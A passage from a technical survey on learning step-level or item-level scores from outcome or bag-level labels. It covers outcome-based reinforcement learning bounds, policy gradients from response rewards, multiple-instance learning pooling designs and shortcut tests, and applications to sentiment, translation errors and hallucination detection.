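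Both papers extend their results to preferences under the Bradley-Terry model. Ren and Xie keep the $H^4$ dependence but add constants that describe how choices respond to scores, and these constants can be large. For example, if two traces' totals differ by 20 points and each point adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing the better trace, people would choose the worse one about once in 500 million comparisons, so their choices would reveal almost nothing about the size of the gap. The bound of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie contains the factor $Ve^{2V}$, where $V$ is the range of the totals. The factor is about 7 for a range of 1 and 110,000 for a range of 5. They attribute the exponential dependence to the Bradley-Terry model rather than to a weakness in their proof.

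### When every step has to be right

Summing scores over steps gives partial credit to a proof with an invalid step, although a single invalid step makes the whole proof invalid. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a process of 100 steps, each right with probability 0.99. On average 99 steps are right, but the chance that all of them are right is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. Maximizing the number of correct steps can also favor a different policy than maximizing the chance that all steps are correct. A policy that gets every step right half the time and ten steps wrong otherwise averages only 95 correct steps, but 50% of its solutions are valid, compared with 37% for the first process.

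Ren and Xie study the case where both the label and the goal are "every step succeeded", so that the outcome is the product of step rewards that are each 0 or 1. They construct a family of problems in which $C$ is at most 2 and, for any learner with $n$ traces, the worst-case expected shortfall from the best policy is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 - n\cdot 2^{1-H}\right).$$

For $H = 20$, the factor $2^{1-H}$ is 1/524,288. With 10,000 traces, the shortfall is still at least 0.245 on a scale where 1 means certain success. It can't fall below 1/8 until the data contain more than 262,144 traces, and each additional step doubles that number.

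The problem is like a lock with 20 two-position switches and one combination that opens it. The data come from someone who sets the switches at random. Each switch is in the right position in half of the attempts, so coverage of single steps is excellent, but only one attempt in 1,048,576 opens the lock. Every other attempt is labeled "failed" and rules out only one combination. Labeling each switch right or wrong would reveal the whole combination after one attempt, because a wrong switch only needs to be flipped. Labeling each attempt with its number of correct switches would also make the problem easy, by the same equations as before.

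"Failed" is a presence label for errors, so the earlier condition that good items must turn up in clean bags applies here too. When the data come from blind guessing, a correctly set switch is in a successful attempt with probability 1/524,288. The labels do identify the combination, but only after an impractical number of attempts. If the solver instead got each step right 95% of the time, 36% of its traces would succeed.

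### Two coefficients for the cases in between

Ren and Xie define two coefficients that identify learnable cases between the sum and the lock. The *reward process coefficient* $\kappa$ measures how much the aggregation rule hides differences in step rewards. For any two candidate sets of step rewards, we can add up their average squared differences over the steps and divide by the average squared difference between the outcomes they predict. $\kappa$ is the largest such ratio. For two lock combinations that differ in every switch, the step differences add up to 20, but the predicted outcomes differ in only two of the 1,048,576 possible attempts, so $\kappa$ is at least about 10 million.

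The second coefficient, the *Bellman inverse coefficient* $\chi$, concerns planning. An algorithm usually computes a step's value by combining its reward with the value of what follows, and $\chi$ measures how much this shrinks differences between step rewards. Adding rewards doesn't shrink these differences, so $\chi = 1$. When rewards are multiplied and the rest of the solution succeeds only 10% of the time, getting the step right instead of wrong changes the result by only 0.1, so $\chi$ is at least $1/0.1^2 = 100$.

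In Ren and Xie's theorem, the number of traces that suffices grows in proportion to $\kappa$ and $\chi$ and otherwise polynomially with the horizon. The theorem assumes that we know the aggregation rule, that we can apply it one step at a time from the end, and that the value of a step depends linearly on the value of the steps after it. Ren and Xie acknowledge that this leaves open which other objectives are learnable.

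Although $\kappa$ is meant for finding good policies, a small $\kappa$ also guarantees that if two sets of step rewards predict similar outcomes, they are similar step by step. Learning item scores requires this property, which plain sums don't generally have. If two candidates differ only in how they divide the same totals between the steps, $\kappa$ is infinite, although we can still learn a good policy.

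### How quickly the trace of an early step fades

Emadi asks how many outcomes it takes to tell whether one particular step was good or bad. In the model, later steps process their input the same way whether that step was good or bad, and the outcome is a yes or no that depends only on the final state. States are abstract, so "therefore $x = 5$" and "we conclude that $x$ equals 5" count as the same state.

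Suppose a solution is always in one of two conditions, on track or off track, and each step switches the condition with probability 0.039. An error usually persists, but sometimes the solver repairs it, and sometimes a sound solution goes wrong for another reason. After many steps, solutions that started well and solutions that started badly look nearly the same. Emadi measures the difference by the chi-squared divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. In this example, each further step leaves at most $(1-2\times0.039)^2 = 0.85$ of it. If every step leaves at most a fraction $\eta$, and the divergence just after the step in question is $\Delta^2$, then a reliable test $d$ steps later needs on the order of

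$$\frac{1}{\eta^{d}\,\Delta^2}$$

outcomes. Turning this around gives the *critical horizon*, the greatest distance at which $n$ outcomes can still reveal the quality of a step:

$$d_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}.$$

With $\eta = 0.85$, $\Delta^2 = 0.2$ and 10,000 outcomes, the limit is about 47 steps. With $\eta = 0.90$, it is about 72. Emadi applies these numbers to a semiconductor line with 50 stages, where tests of the finished product would be too few in the first case and enough in the second. In general, however, the formula gives only an upper limit, and a real test may fall short of it. At $\eta = 0.85$, doubling the number of outcomes adds only about four steps, and reaching 94 steps would take 20 million outcomes.

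Several attempts from the same starting point can also help less than their number suggests. If the outcomes of $W$ attempts have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they are worth only

$$\frac{W}{1+(W-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, which never exceeds $1/\rho$. With $\rho = 0.2$, 500 attempts are worth about five, which extends the critical horizon by ten steps at $\eta = 0.85$. This limit doesn't apply to every use of repeated attempts. Once the prefix is fixed, independently sampled continuations are uncorrelated, and 500 of them measure that prefix's chance of success to within about two percentage points. The limit matters when the attempts share randomness, or when we want to learn about a kind of step and all the attempts repeat the peculiarities of one problem.

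A *checkpoint*, where someone examines the solution so far, shortens the distance from a step to the next label. The hardest step to judge is the one just after a checkpoint, because the next label is furthest away. If all steps blur the difference equally, spacing the checkpoints evenly makes the hardest step as easy to judge as possible. With $m$ evenly spaced checkpoints, the longest gap is $H/(m+1)$, rounded up.

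For a trace of 200 steps with $\eta = 0.85$ and $\Delta^2 = 0.2$, one checkpoint in the middle leaves gaps of 100 steps and requires about 57 million samples. Four checkpoints leave gaps of 40 steps and require roughly 3,300. Emadi proves that when some steps lose more information than others, it is optimal to place each checkpoint as late as the sample budget allows, which puts more checkpoints where information disappears fastest. A few human labels on prefixes may therefore replace a label on every step, though the number needed still grows almost in proportion to the length of the trace.

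### Why the answers differ

In some of these results, learning from outcome labels is only moderately harder than learning from step labels, and in others it is exponentially harder. The theorems differ in their assumptions and goals.

| Result | How steps produce the outcome | Coverage | What the learner must find | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia, Rakhlin and Xie | Sum | Enters through $C$ | Values of policies | Polynomial in $H$ |
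| Ren and Xie, sums | Sum, with noise | Enters through $C$ | A good policy | Polynomial in $H$ |
| Ren and Xie, all-success | Product | $C$ at most 2 | A good policy | Exponential in $H$ |
| Emadi | Yes or no from the final state | Not used | Whether one early step was good | Exponential in the distance |

The aggregation rule and coverage are partly interchangeable. We can write the lock as a sum if all switches earn 0 except the last, which earns 1 when the whole combination is right. The last reward then depends on the earlier switches, so the state has to include the full history. The theorem for sums applies, but the exponential factor moves from the rule to coverage. $C$ is now $2^{20}$, because the right history and action appear in the data only once in about a million attempts. The same shift happens when a program checks the final answer of a written solution, since we can always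 treat the result as a reward for the last step.

Emadi also attributes the disagreement with Jia, Rakhlin and Xie to coverage, which in this setting worsens exponentially with the horizon. Coverage can't be the whole explanation, because in the two-condition example about half of the solutions can be in each condition at every step, so coverage of these conditions stays good however long the trace is. The other difference is that Emadi's test uses only outcomes, although the learner in the model can see every intermediate state.

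Suppose we can recognise the two conditions but don't know which is the good one, and we want to know how much a step's result matters 60 steps later. The true difference in the success rate is 0.8 percentage points. Comparing the outcomes of 10,000 traces directly gives a standard error of about 1 point, which is too large to detect the effect. But we can also use the traces to estimate how often the condition changes at each step. Multiplying the 60 estimates together gives the size of the effect to within about 3%, and we then need the outcomes only to tell which final condition is good.

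Emadi notes that value networks trained on outcomes tend to give nearly constant predictions for early steps, and argues that this is optimal given the information they have. The calculation suggests that it's optimal only for a learner that can't use the intermediate states. For text, the hardest part of using them may be recognising which differently worded prefixes are in the same state.

The results so far assume fixed data, but an online learner chooses what to try and has to obtain coverage for itself. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns from outcomes alone. The number of attempts it needs depends on *coverability*, which measures how well a single data set could cover all the policies being considered. The paper also proves that learning from outcomes can require exponentially more attempts than learning from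 feedback on every step. Since the algorithm is efficient when coverability is good, such a gap can arise only where coverability is poor or another of the algorithm's assumptions fails. In the lock example, someone who learns after each attempt which switches are right needs only one failure, while someone who learns only whether the lock opened has to try about half a million combinations on average. The approach extends to preferences with the same statistical efficiency.

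### Correct on average: training directly on response rewards

Another way to avoid the problem is not to estimate step scores. *Policy gradient* methods sample complete responses and adjust the model to make each choice more or less likely, depending on the reward that followed. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that the reward of the whole response is enough for an unbiased estimate of this adjustment (the gradient). If the response's reward is the sum of unknown token rewards, using only the sum gives, on average, the same gradient as using the token rewards.

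The proof splits the response's reward into the reward from before a given token and the reward from that token on. A method with token rewards would use only the later part. The earlier part is already fixed when the model picks the token, so it is the same for every token the model might pick. Because the probabilities of those tokens must add up to 1, the earlier part's effect on the gradient averages out to zero.

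A gradient estimate that is correct on average can still require many responses to be accurate. Suppose a model makes 20 independent choices between two options, picks each option with probability 1/2, and earns 1 point for each right choice. If we reward each choice with its own point minus the average of 1/2, every response gives exactly the right gradient, which is 0.25 for each choice. If we instead reward each choice with the total minus its average of 10, the estimate is still 0.25 on average, but random variation in the other 19 choices gives it a standard deviation of about 1.1. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gradient then takes 1,900 responses, or 9,900 if the model makes 100 choices.

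A better baseline reduces this noise. He et al. weight each token by its advantage, which is the expected reward after the token minus the expected reward just before it. PPO, a common training algorithm, estimates the expected reward before each token with an additional network. GRPO and two similar methods save memory by using one baseline for the entire response. If a solution fails because of its third step, they penalize the correct steps after it as much as the mistake, and rely on other responses to cancel this out. He et al. propose TRePO, which estimates the expected rewards by sampling new continuations from selected points. He et al. expect TRePO and PPO to learn more efficiently, provided that TRePO gets enough samples and PPO's network has a good starting point.

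The theorem also assumes that the response's reward is the sum of the rewards we care about. When a program gives full marks to a response that has a right answer but contains a wrong step, the gradient increases the probability of that wrong step. On the lock, using the outcome as the reward also gives an unbiased gradient, but the estimate is zero for every failed attempt, so a model that starts by guessing would make about a million attempts, on average, before it learned anything.

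## Tests on data with planted item labels

Synthetic data are useful for checking whether a neural network learns the item scores. The experimenter chooses which items are positive and which rule turns them into bag labels, hides the item labels during training, and then compares the network's item scores with the planted values. If the network may be relying on a cue that only tends to accompany bad items, the experimenter can also move the cue and check whether the predictions move with it.

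### From item scores to a bag prediction

Much depends on the pooling function. Let the items in a bag have scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ between 0 (good) and 1 (bad). The maximum and the mean give the predictions

$$P_{\max} = \max_i s_i, \qquad P_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i.$$

The weighted average for which Jia and colleagues proved their uniqueness theorem is a *softmax-weighted sum*:

$$P = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\alpha}}.$$

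During training, an item's score moves according to its gradient, the change in the prediction per unit change in the score. For the softmax-weighted sum, the gradient is $w_i\bigl(1+(s_i-P)/\alpha\bigr)$. The table gives the gradients for a bag with scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9.

| Pooling function | Prediction | Gradient at 0.1 | Gradient at 0.2 | Gradient at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
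| Mean | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Softmax-weighted, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.87 | −0.05 | −0.07 | 1.12 |
| Softmax-weighted, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.70 |

With the maximum, the label trains only the top item's score. If that item is good and the bag is positive, training raises its score further and ignores the item that made the bag positive. With the mean, one bad item raises the scores of all the others in its bag as much as its own. The mean also fits presence labels badly even when the item scores are correct, because one bad item among ten gives a prediction of 0.1 where the label is 1.

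At a temperature of 0.2, the softmax-weighted sum behaves almost like the maximum, except that the two low scores have negative gradients. Training on a positive bag therefore pushes high and low scores apart. On a clean bag, the top score falls and the low ones rise slightly. Gradients are negative only for items that score more than $\alpha$ below the prediction, so at a temperature of 1 all the scores move in the same direction.

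Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, let a network learn the weights instead. It first turns each item into a list of numbers, its features $h_k$. A second small network, with parameters $w$ and $V$, then computes an *attention weight*

$$a_k = \frac{\exp\bigl(w^\top\tanh(Vh_k)\bigr)}{\sum_j \exp\bigl(w^\top\tanh(Vh_j)\bigr)},$$

and a classifier predicts the bag's label from the weighted average of the features, $\sum_k a_k h_k$. Items receive gradient through their features, in proportion to their weights, and also through the weights themselves.

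Ilse and colleagues propose using the weights to point doctors to suspicious regions of tissue images, but they describe the weights as only a proxy for item scores. The weights in a bag always add up to 1, so the sentence in a one-sentence answer gets a weight of 1 whether it is true or false, while four equally false sentences in one answer might get 0.25 each. A weight also measures how much an item influences the prediction but not in which direction, so an item that proves a bag is clean may well get the highest weight.

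### Three tests with a built-in shortcut

Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, planted an item of this kind to see whether popular networks would misuse it. In their *presence test*, each item is a list of 16 random numbers. Background items have numbers scattered around 0. Each positive bag has one to four positive items, whose numbers either scatter more widely or centre on 1. Every negative training bag, but no positive one, also contains a decoy item whose numbers are all close to −10.

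A network can fit these labels by detecting positive items. It can also fit them by labeling every bag positive unless it contains the decoy, which is easier to learn because the decoy is so conspicuous. In the test data, Raff and Holt moved the decoy from the negative bags to the positive ones. This doesn't affect a network that detects positive items, but a network that relies on the decoy labels positive bags negative and negative bags positive.

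In chatbot answers, the decoy might be a closing line such as "Please check this with a professional", if careful writers always added it and careless ones never did. A grader that had learned to look for this line would approve any false answer that ended with it. Spammers and malware authors already get past filters this way, by adding harmless content.

The other two tests use a different rule, in which a bag is positive only if it contains items of two particular kinds. In the *two-kinds test*, negative bags have one item of one kind, positive bags have one to four of each, and the same decoy moves between training and testing. The *frequency test* has no decoy, and its negative training bags have one or two items of a single kind, while positive ones have one or two of each. A network can do well in training by counting these items without telling the kinds apart, since calling a bag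 positive when it has at least three of them identifies three quarters of the positive bags with no false alarms. In the test data, each negative bag has 35 to 40 items of one kind, so a network that counts will rate it strongly positive.

Raff and Holt trained each network on 100,000 bags and tested it on 10,000. They count a test as failed if the AUC is above 0.5 in training but below 0.5 in testing. An AUC of 0 means the network ranks every positive bag below every negative one.

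| Network | Presence test, training and test AUC | Two-kinds test | Frequency test |
|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | 0.998, 1.000 | 0.999, 0.000 | 0.744, 0.496 |
| CausalMIL | 0.999, 1.000 | 0.745, 0.500 | 0.752, 0.602 |
| MI-Net | 1.000, 0.000 | 0.807, 0.827 | 0.992, 1.000 |
| Attention network of Ilse and colleagues | 1.000, 0.000 | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.999, 0.477 |
| TransMIL | 1.000, 0.000 | 0.949, 0.000 | 0.998, 1.000 |
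| GNN-MIL | 1.000, 0.000 | 0.997, 0.678 | 0.995, 0.000 |
| Hopfield network | 0.495, 0.488 | 0.540, 0.503 | 0.493, 0.515 |

Four networks learned the presence test perfectly in training and then ranked the test bags exactly backwards. One of them, GNN-MIL, which links the items of a bag in a graph, did the same on the frequency test. The Hopfield network hardly learned anything, even in training.

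In Raff and Holt's comparison, only mi-Net and CausalMIL passed the presence test. mi-Net scores each item separately and takes the maximum. Adding an item can never lower a maximum, so the decoy can't count as evidence that a bag is clean. CausalMIL infers item labels with a probabilistic model that has the presence rule built in. The design of mi-Net dates from 2002, so CausalMIL was the only deep method published after 2016 to pass.

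The tests didn't include a softmax-weighted sum, but at a low temperature a decoy should affect it almost as little as it affects the maximum. At a temperature of 0.2, for example, adding a decoy that scores 0 to five items that score 0.9 lowers the prediction only from 0.900 to 0.898. The weights increase with the scores, so a low-scoring item can't dominate the prediction as it can in an attention network.

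Passing one of these tests is weaker evidence than failing it, because a method can pass without learning the rule. Raff and Holt also ran older methods based on support vector machines. One of them gives every item its bag's label and ignores the presence rule, yet it had a test AUC of 0.998 on the presence test. On the two-kinds test, two other methods reached about 0.82 for the wrong reason. Positive bags contained more items of the relevant kinds, so their largest values tended to be more extreme, and the methods relied on that difference. mi-Net fails the two-kinds test because it takes a maximum over separately scored items, which cannot require two kinds at once. Its results stayed the same when Raff and Holt removed the decoy, so the decoy did not cause the failure.

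All three tests also measure predictions for bags, not for items. Failing the presence test was in one sense reasonable, because both rules fitted the training labels perfectly and nothing in the failing networks' design favoured the intended one. If the label had been "leaves out a required warning", the correct rule would have been to look for something missing, which mi-Net couldn't have learned. For item scoring, someone who knows the aggregation rule therefore has to build it into the network.

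### Which designs can learn item scores

Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, offered a theoretical explanation for these results. Their main condition is that anything a network adds to an item's prediction from outside the item must be something a function of that item alone could express. mi-Net meets this condition, but MI-Net doesn't because it merges all the items' features before it predicts anything. *LadderMIL* (2025) later used the same condition to analyse its own method.

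For networks with attention, the question is where the weight enters. Let $p$ be a classifier that turns features into a score. Jang and Kwon compare three designs:

$$\text{attention: } p\Bigl(\sum_i a_i h_i\Bigr), \qquad \text{additive: } \sum_i p(a_i h_i), \qquad \text{conjunctive: } \sum_i a_i\,p(h_i).$$

Attention pooling never scores individual items. Additive pooling does, but an item's score depends on its attention weight, which depends on the rest of the bag. Suppose a sentence has a single feature with the value 4, and $p$ is the logistic function. Under additive pooling, the sentence would score 0.97 with a weight of 0.9 and 0.60 with a weight of 0.1. Conjunctive pooling applies the weight after the classifier, so the sentence scores 0.98 in every bag.

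Jang and Kwon conclude that methods that pool separate item scores without attention can learn item labels if the items are independent, but that only conjunctive pooling can do so in general. They tested this on bags they built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. The table reports macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the classes. A perfect score is 1.

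| Method | Pooling | Macro-F1, bags | Macro-F1, items | AUC, bags | AUC, items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention MIL | attention | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Loss-Attention | attention | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| SA-AbMILP | attention | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| TransMIL | attention | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Additive MIL | additive | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Conjunctive MIL | conjunctive | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

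TransMIL was the best method for bags but the worst for items, which it ranked barely better than guessing. Anyone choosing a method by its bag scores would have picked it. Conjunctive MIL was slightly worse on bags but much better on items. Attention did help with bags in another of the paper's experiments, where the items depended on each other. In that experiment, mi-Net and two similar methods had a macro-F1 of at most 0.36 on bags, compared with 0.75 for Conjunctive MIL and 0.77 for a network that kept all the information about every item.

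These experiments are better evidence for conjunctive pooling than the theorem is. The theorem is meant to cover any dependence between items, including pictures where spoons and forks always appear together. But there, a conjunctive network could score forks 1 and spoons 0, put all its attention on the fork, and still fit every label.

The gap seems to come from a step in the proof. Jang and Kwon use the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, which requires a limit on how far each item can move the total. They substitute the average errors for these limits and take them to be close to zero because training minimises the error, which assumes much of what they set out to prove.

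The formula for conjunctive pooling also allows a network to rely on Raff and Holt's decoy. Suppose a network gives the decoy a score of 0 and nearly all the attention whenever it is present, and gives every other item a score of 1. It would then predict about 0 for negative training bags and 1 for positive ones, even though every background item has the wrong score. An experiment would be needed to show whether training produces such a network.

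### When an item's value depends on what came before

One of Jang and Kwon's theorems applies their condition to recurrent networks, which read the items in order and carry a memory from one to the next. It states that a network can't learn item labels if it uses a recurrent network to extract item features. They tested this on synthetic time series with planted relevant time points, measuring how well Conjunctive MIL ranked those points on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.676 without a recurrent network, 0.620 with one, and 0.714 when only the attention weights could use the recurrent network.

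This makes sense if an item's label depends on the item alone, but the label of a reasoning step such as "so $x = 5$" also depends on the steps before it. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) had already planted values that depend on the past, and the recurrent networks did best on that data.

In these tests, the items are the steps of an agent moving through a simple simulated world, and each bag is a whole episode. In four of the five tasks, an episode lasts at most 100 steps and the network sees only the agent's position and actions. The reward for a step in the treasure zone depends on something the current position doesn't show. In the Key task, the treasure is worth nothing unless the agent has already collected a key from another zone. In the Timer task, the reward for each step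 in the treasure zone is −1 during the first half of the episode and +1 after that. The fifth task adapts Lunar Lander, a standard spacecraft simulation, so that after 50 steps on the landing pad the craft has to take off again and hover.

A program calculated the reward for each step, but the networks received only the total for each episode. Early and colleagues compared four networks. One had no memory and scored each step separately. An "embedding" network read the whole episode and predicted only the total, so they estimated step rewards by having it predict a total after every step and taking the differences between successive totals. The last two networks also had a memory but predicted a reward for each step, and were trained to make the sum of these rewards match the episode's total. One of them had an extra connection that passed the current step directly to the part that predicts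 rewards. The table gives the mean squared errors on the Key task.

| Network | Error in episode totals | Error in step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Memory, predicts only the total | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Memory, predicts step rewards | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| Memory, predicts step rewards, extra connection | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The network that predicted only totals had the smallest error on totals, though its lead over the last network was within the margin of error. Its average error on step rewards was about ten times the last network's, and nearly as large as that of a network with no memory. Training penalizes errors in its predicted total only at the end of an episode, so the network can move credit between steps.

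The other two networks could also have used their memory to move credit between items. They mostly didn't, perhaps because Early and colleagues limited the memory to two numbers, which they knew was enough for the planted rules. Someone who trains on human verdicts doesn't know how much memory the judge's rule requires.

Early and colleagues then trained new agents on the learned rewards and scored them with the planted rewards. Of the learned models, the last network produced the best agents. On the Timer task and Lunar Lander, these agents outperformed agents that had received the planted rewards and the hidden information directly. The researchers suggest that some errors in the learned rewards may have made the task easier to learn. If so, an agent's success does not prove that its step rewards were accurate.

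To imitate unreliable labels, they swapped the totals of randomly chosen episodes. With fewer than 30% of the labels swapped, the last network still did better than the network without memory did on perfect labels, except for step rewards on the Timer task. They left out Lunar Lander because training on it took too long.

Random swaps are milder than human labelling errors because they don't favour any kind of step. Early and colleagues used no human labels, but they mention the *peak-end rule*, a finding in psychology that people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. Suppose one episode has steps worth 5, 8, 5 and 2, for a total of 20, and another has steps worth 2, 8, 2 and 6, for a total of 18. A judge who averages the best and last steps would give them 5 and 7, and so would prefer the episode with the lower total.

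With enough verdicts, a recurrent network could learn this judge's rule and predict new verdicts very well. Its step scores would then give the last step far too much credit, and the low error on the verdicts would not reveal the mistake. In a synthetic test, the mistake would be clear from comparing the step scores with the planted rewards, but finding it with human verdicts requires separate judgements of the steps.

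## Tests on documents and images whose human item labels were held back

Some collections of documents have human labels for both whole documents and the items within them. Researchers can train a model on the document labels alone, then check its item scores against the item labels. Unlike planted labels, these labels come from people, who disagree, overlook things and don't follow a stated aggregation rule.

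### Sentence sentiment from review ratings

Star ratings are easy to collect in bulk. Angelidis and Lapata (2017), in *Multiple Instance Learning Networks for Fine-Grained Sentiment Analysis*, used about 335,000 Yelp reviews, rated from 1 to 5, and 348,000 IMDB film reviews, rated from 1 to 10. Their network predicts a rating for each sentence separately and combines the predictions with attention weights. Jang and Kwon later found that this conjunctive design did best on items in their digit experiments.

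For the test, three crowd workers judged each sentence in 100 Yelp reviews and 97 IMDB reviews as negative, neutral or positive, which gave 2,094 labelled sentences. Workers also judged the same reviews clause by clause. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Yelp sentences | Yelp clauses | IMDB sentences | IMDB clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label for everything | 19.0 | 17.0 | 18.3 | 21.5 |
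| Review's predicted rating copied to every item | 55.3 | 51.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| Separate item scores learned from ratings | 63.4 | 59.9 | 64.0 | 59.9 |
| Network trained on the item labels | 56.2 | 60.0 | 58.3 | 63.0 |

The network trained on ratings beat the one trained on item labels on sentences, roughly tied with it on Yelp clauses and lost to it on IMDB clauses. But it had about 250,000 rated reviews, while the other network had only one or two thousand labelled items. A few thousand reviews were enough for it to overtake the other network everywhere except on IMDB clauses. So many ratings can replace a small set of item labels, but one rating is less useful than one sentence label. The ratings also didn't determine which scores counted as "neutral", so Angelidis and Lapata chose two cut-off scores by cross-validation on the sentence labels.

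A cruder method comes close on IMDB sentences, scoring 62.1. It copies the review's predicted rating to every sentence and multiplies it by the sentence's attention weight. Most of its gain comes from finding neutral sentences. It still can't distinguish praise from complaints within a review, and in one four-star review it gave a positive score to a complaint about lukewarm food.

In 2015, Kotzias and colleagues had already trained a sentence sentiment model on reviews by averaging its sentence predictions and requiring similar sentences to get similar scores. On their test sets of 1,000 positive or negative sentences from each site, their method was right about 86% of the time, compared with 94% and 92% for Angelidis and Lapata's network. Most of that difference came from better sentence features. When Angelidis and Lapata gave Kotzias's method the features from their network, it reached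 93% and 91%.

Sentiment suits this kind of learning because a sentence like "The food was good" appears in reviews with every rating and means much the same in all of them. The data therefore contain the varied combinations that the proofs require.

### Which words in a translation are wrong

Whether a word in a translation is wrong depends on the source text and the words around it. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which six teams predicted the quality of machine-translated sentences and tried to find the words responsible. Annotators rated each translation from 1 to 100 and, unless they thought it perfect, highlighted the wrong words. The test set covered four language pairs and had 4,590 translations, of which 3,355 were imperfect. A word counted as wrong if most annotators had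 highlighted it.

A team from the University of Lisbon and the company Unbabel submitted the best entry that used no word labels. They trained a network on sentence ratings and computed each word's error score by multiplying the network's attention to the word by the size of the word's features. The team also entered a version trained on word labels. The overall winners, from Kyoto, made synthetic word labels by comparing machine translations with existing human translations. The table shows the share of wrong words each method found. If a translation has five wrong words, for example, this is the share of them that are among the five words with the highest error scores.

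| Language pair | Random scores | Sentence ratings only | Ratings and word labels | Synthetic word labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian–English | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Romanian–English | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Russian–German | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| German–Chinese | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.57 |

Sentence ratings carry information about individual words. For the first two language pairs, the version without word labels achieved most of the performance of the version with them. The teams had no sentence ratings for the last two pairs, so their models had to generalize from other languages, and both versions did much worse.

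A model's success at predicting ratings was a poor guide to how well it found errors. On Romanian–English, three systems each had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ratings, but they found 38%, 42% and 68% of the wrong words. The first two used the same sentence model and differed only in how they extracted word scores from it.

The comparison with word labels is flawed because the training labels came from post-editing, while the test labels came from annotators who highlighted wrong words. In post-editing, a person corrects a translation and a program marks the words that changed. In the translation "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal", most annotators highlighted "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal", but the post-editing labels marked every word as wrong because the editor had reordered the sentence. Post-editing marked 22% of the Romanian–English words, and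 highlighting marked only 13%. A model trained on highlighted words might have done even better.

Fomicheva and colleagues also ranked words only within translations that had errors, so their scoring did not penalize a method that would raise false alarms in perfect translations.

Those models date from 2021, and newer systems get their word labels from other sources. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, built one model for sentence scores and a separate one that writes out the errors. Lyu, Song and Qu (2026), in *Is Human Annotation Necessary?*, used no human labels. They trained a language model on error annotations it had generated itself, and it found errors more accurately than models trained on human annotations. Most translation metrics still give one number per sentence, according to *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025).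 But if a language model can produce usable word labels at almost no cost, there is less reason to extract them from sentence ratings.

### Unsupported words in summaries

To measure how much is lost by using coarse labels, a study has to change only the labels. Goyal and Durrett (2021) come closest to this in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*. They used 2,500 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, 2,000 for training and 500 for testing, in which people had highlighted the words that the article didn't support. Their items were grammatical links between two words, such as a verb and its object.

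One version of the network learned from a label on each link, while the other learned only from whether the summary contained any highlighted word. The second version's loss used the probability that at least one link is bad, assuming that each link is bad independently of the others. It also treated any link that occurred in the article as good.

| Labels used in training | F1, links | F1, words | Accuracy on summaries |
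|---|---|---|---|
| One per link | 73.7 | 65.0 | 78.7 |
| One per summary | 63.9 | 59.1 | 70.9 |

The accuracy figures weight good and bad summaries equally. A network that judged each summary as a whole, without scoring links, had an accuracy of 65.6, so building in the presence rule improved accuracy even on whole summaries.

Scores were therefore ten points lower on links and six points lower on words with the coarse labels. The loss would probably be larger if people had judged each summary as a whole. Goyal and Durrett derived each summary's label from its highlighted words, so the presence rule held exactly. A person who only answers "is this summary accurate?" may miss a word that a careful highlighter would catch.

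### Hallucinations located from response labels

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or that its sources don't support. Since 2025, researchers have applied multiple-instance learning to hallucinations, with a response as the bag and its tokens (words or pieces of words) as the items. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (Niu, Haddadi and Pang, 2025) scores each token from the language model's internal state when it generated that token. Training widens the gap between the average of roughly the top tenth of the scores in a false response and the same average in a correct one. A second term in the loss keeps neighbouring tokens' scores similar.

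This method, HaMI, produces a score for each token, but its published results measure how well it ranks whole responses. The labels also came from GPT-4.1, not from people. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) repeated the comparison with labels from GPT-5 mini. On trivia answers by an 8-billion-parameter model, HaMI had an AUC of 0.865, and a version that also used the agreement between several answers to the same question reached 0.923. That agreement is a single number for the whole response, so it raised the AUC without adding any information about which token is wrong.

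Fujikawa and Sato's own network matched this with 0.924, without extra answers. It takes the highest value of each feature across all tokens and scores the resulting list, so it has no token scores to check. Fujikawa and Sato leave locating errors to future work and call for evaluation with independent human annotations.

Their labels have another weakness as a source of token scores, because GPT-5 mini rechecked only the responses it had first judged false. The researchers discarded a response if the two verdicts differed. This removes some false alarms but no missed errors, and Doran and Ray's proof allows only for false alarms.

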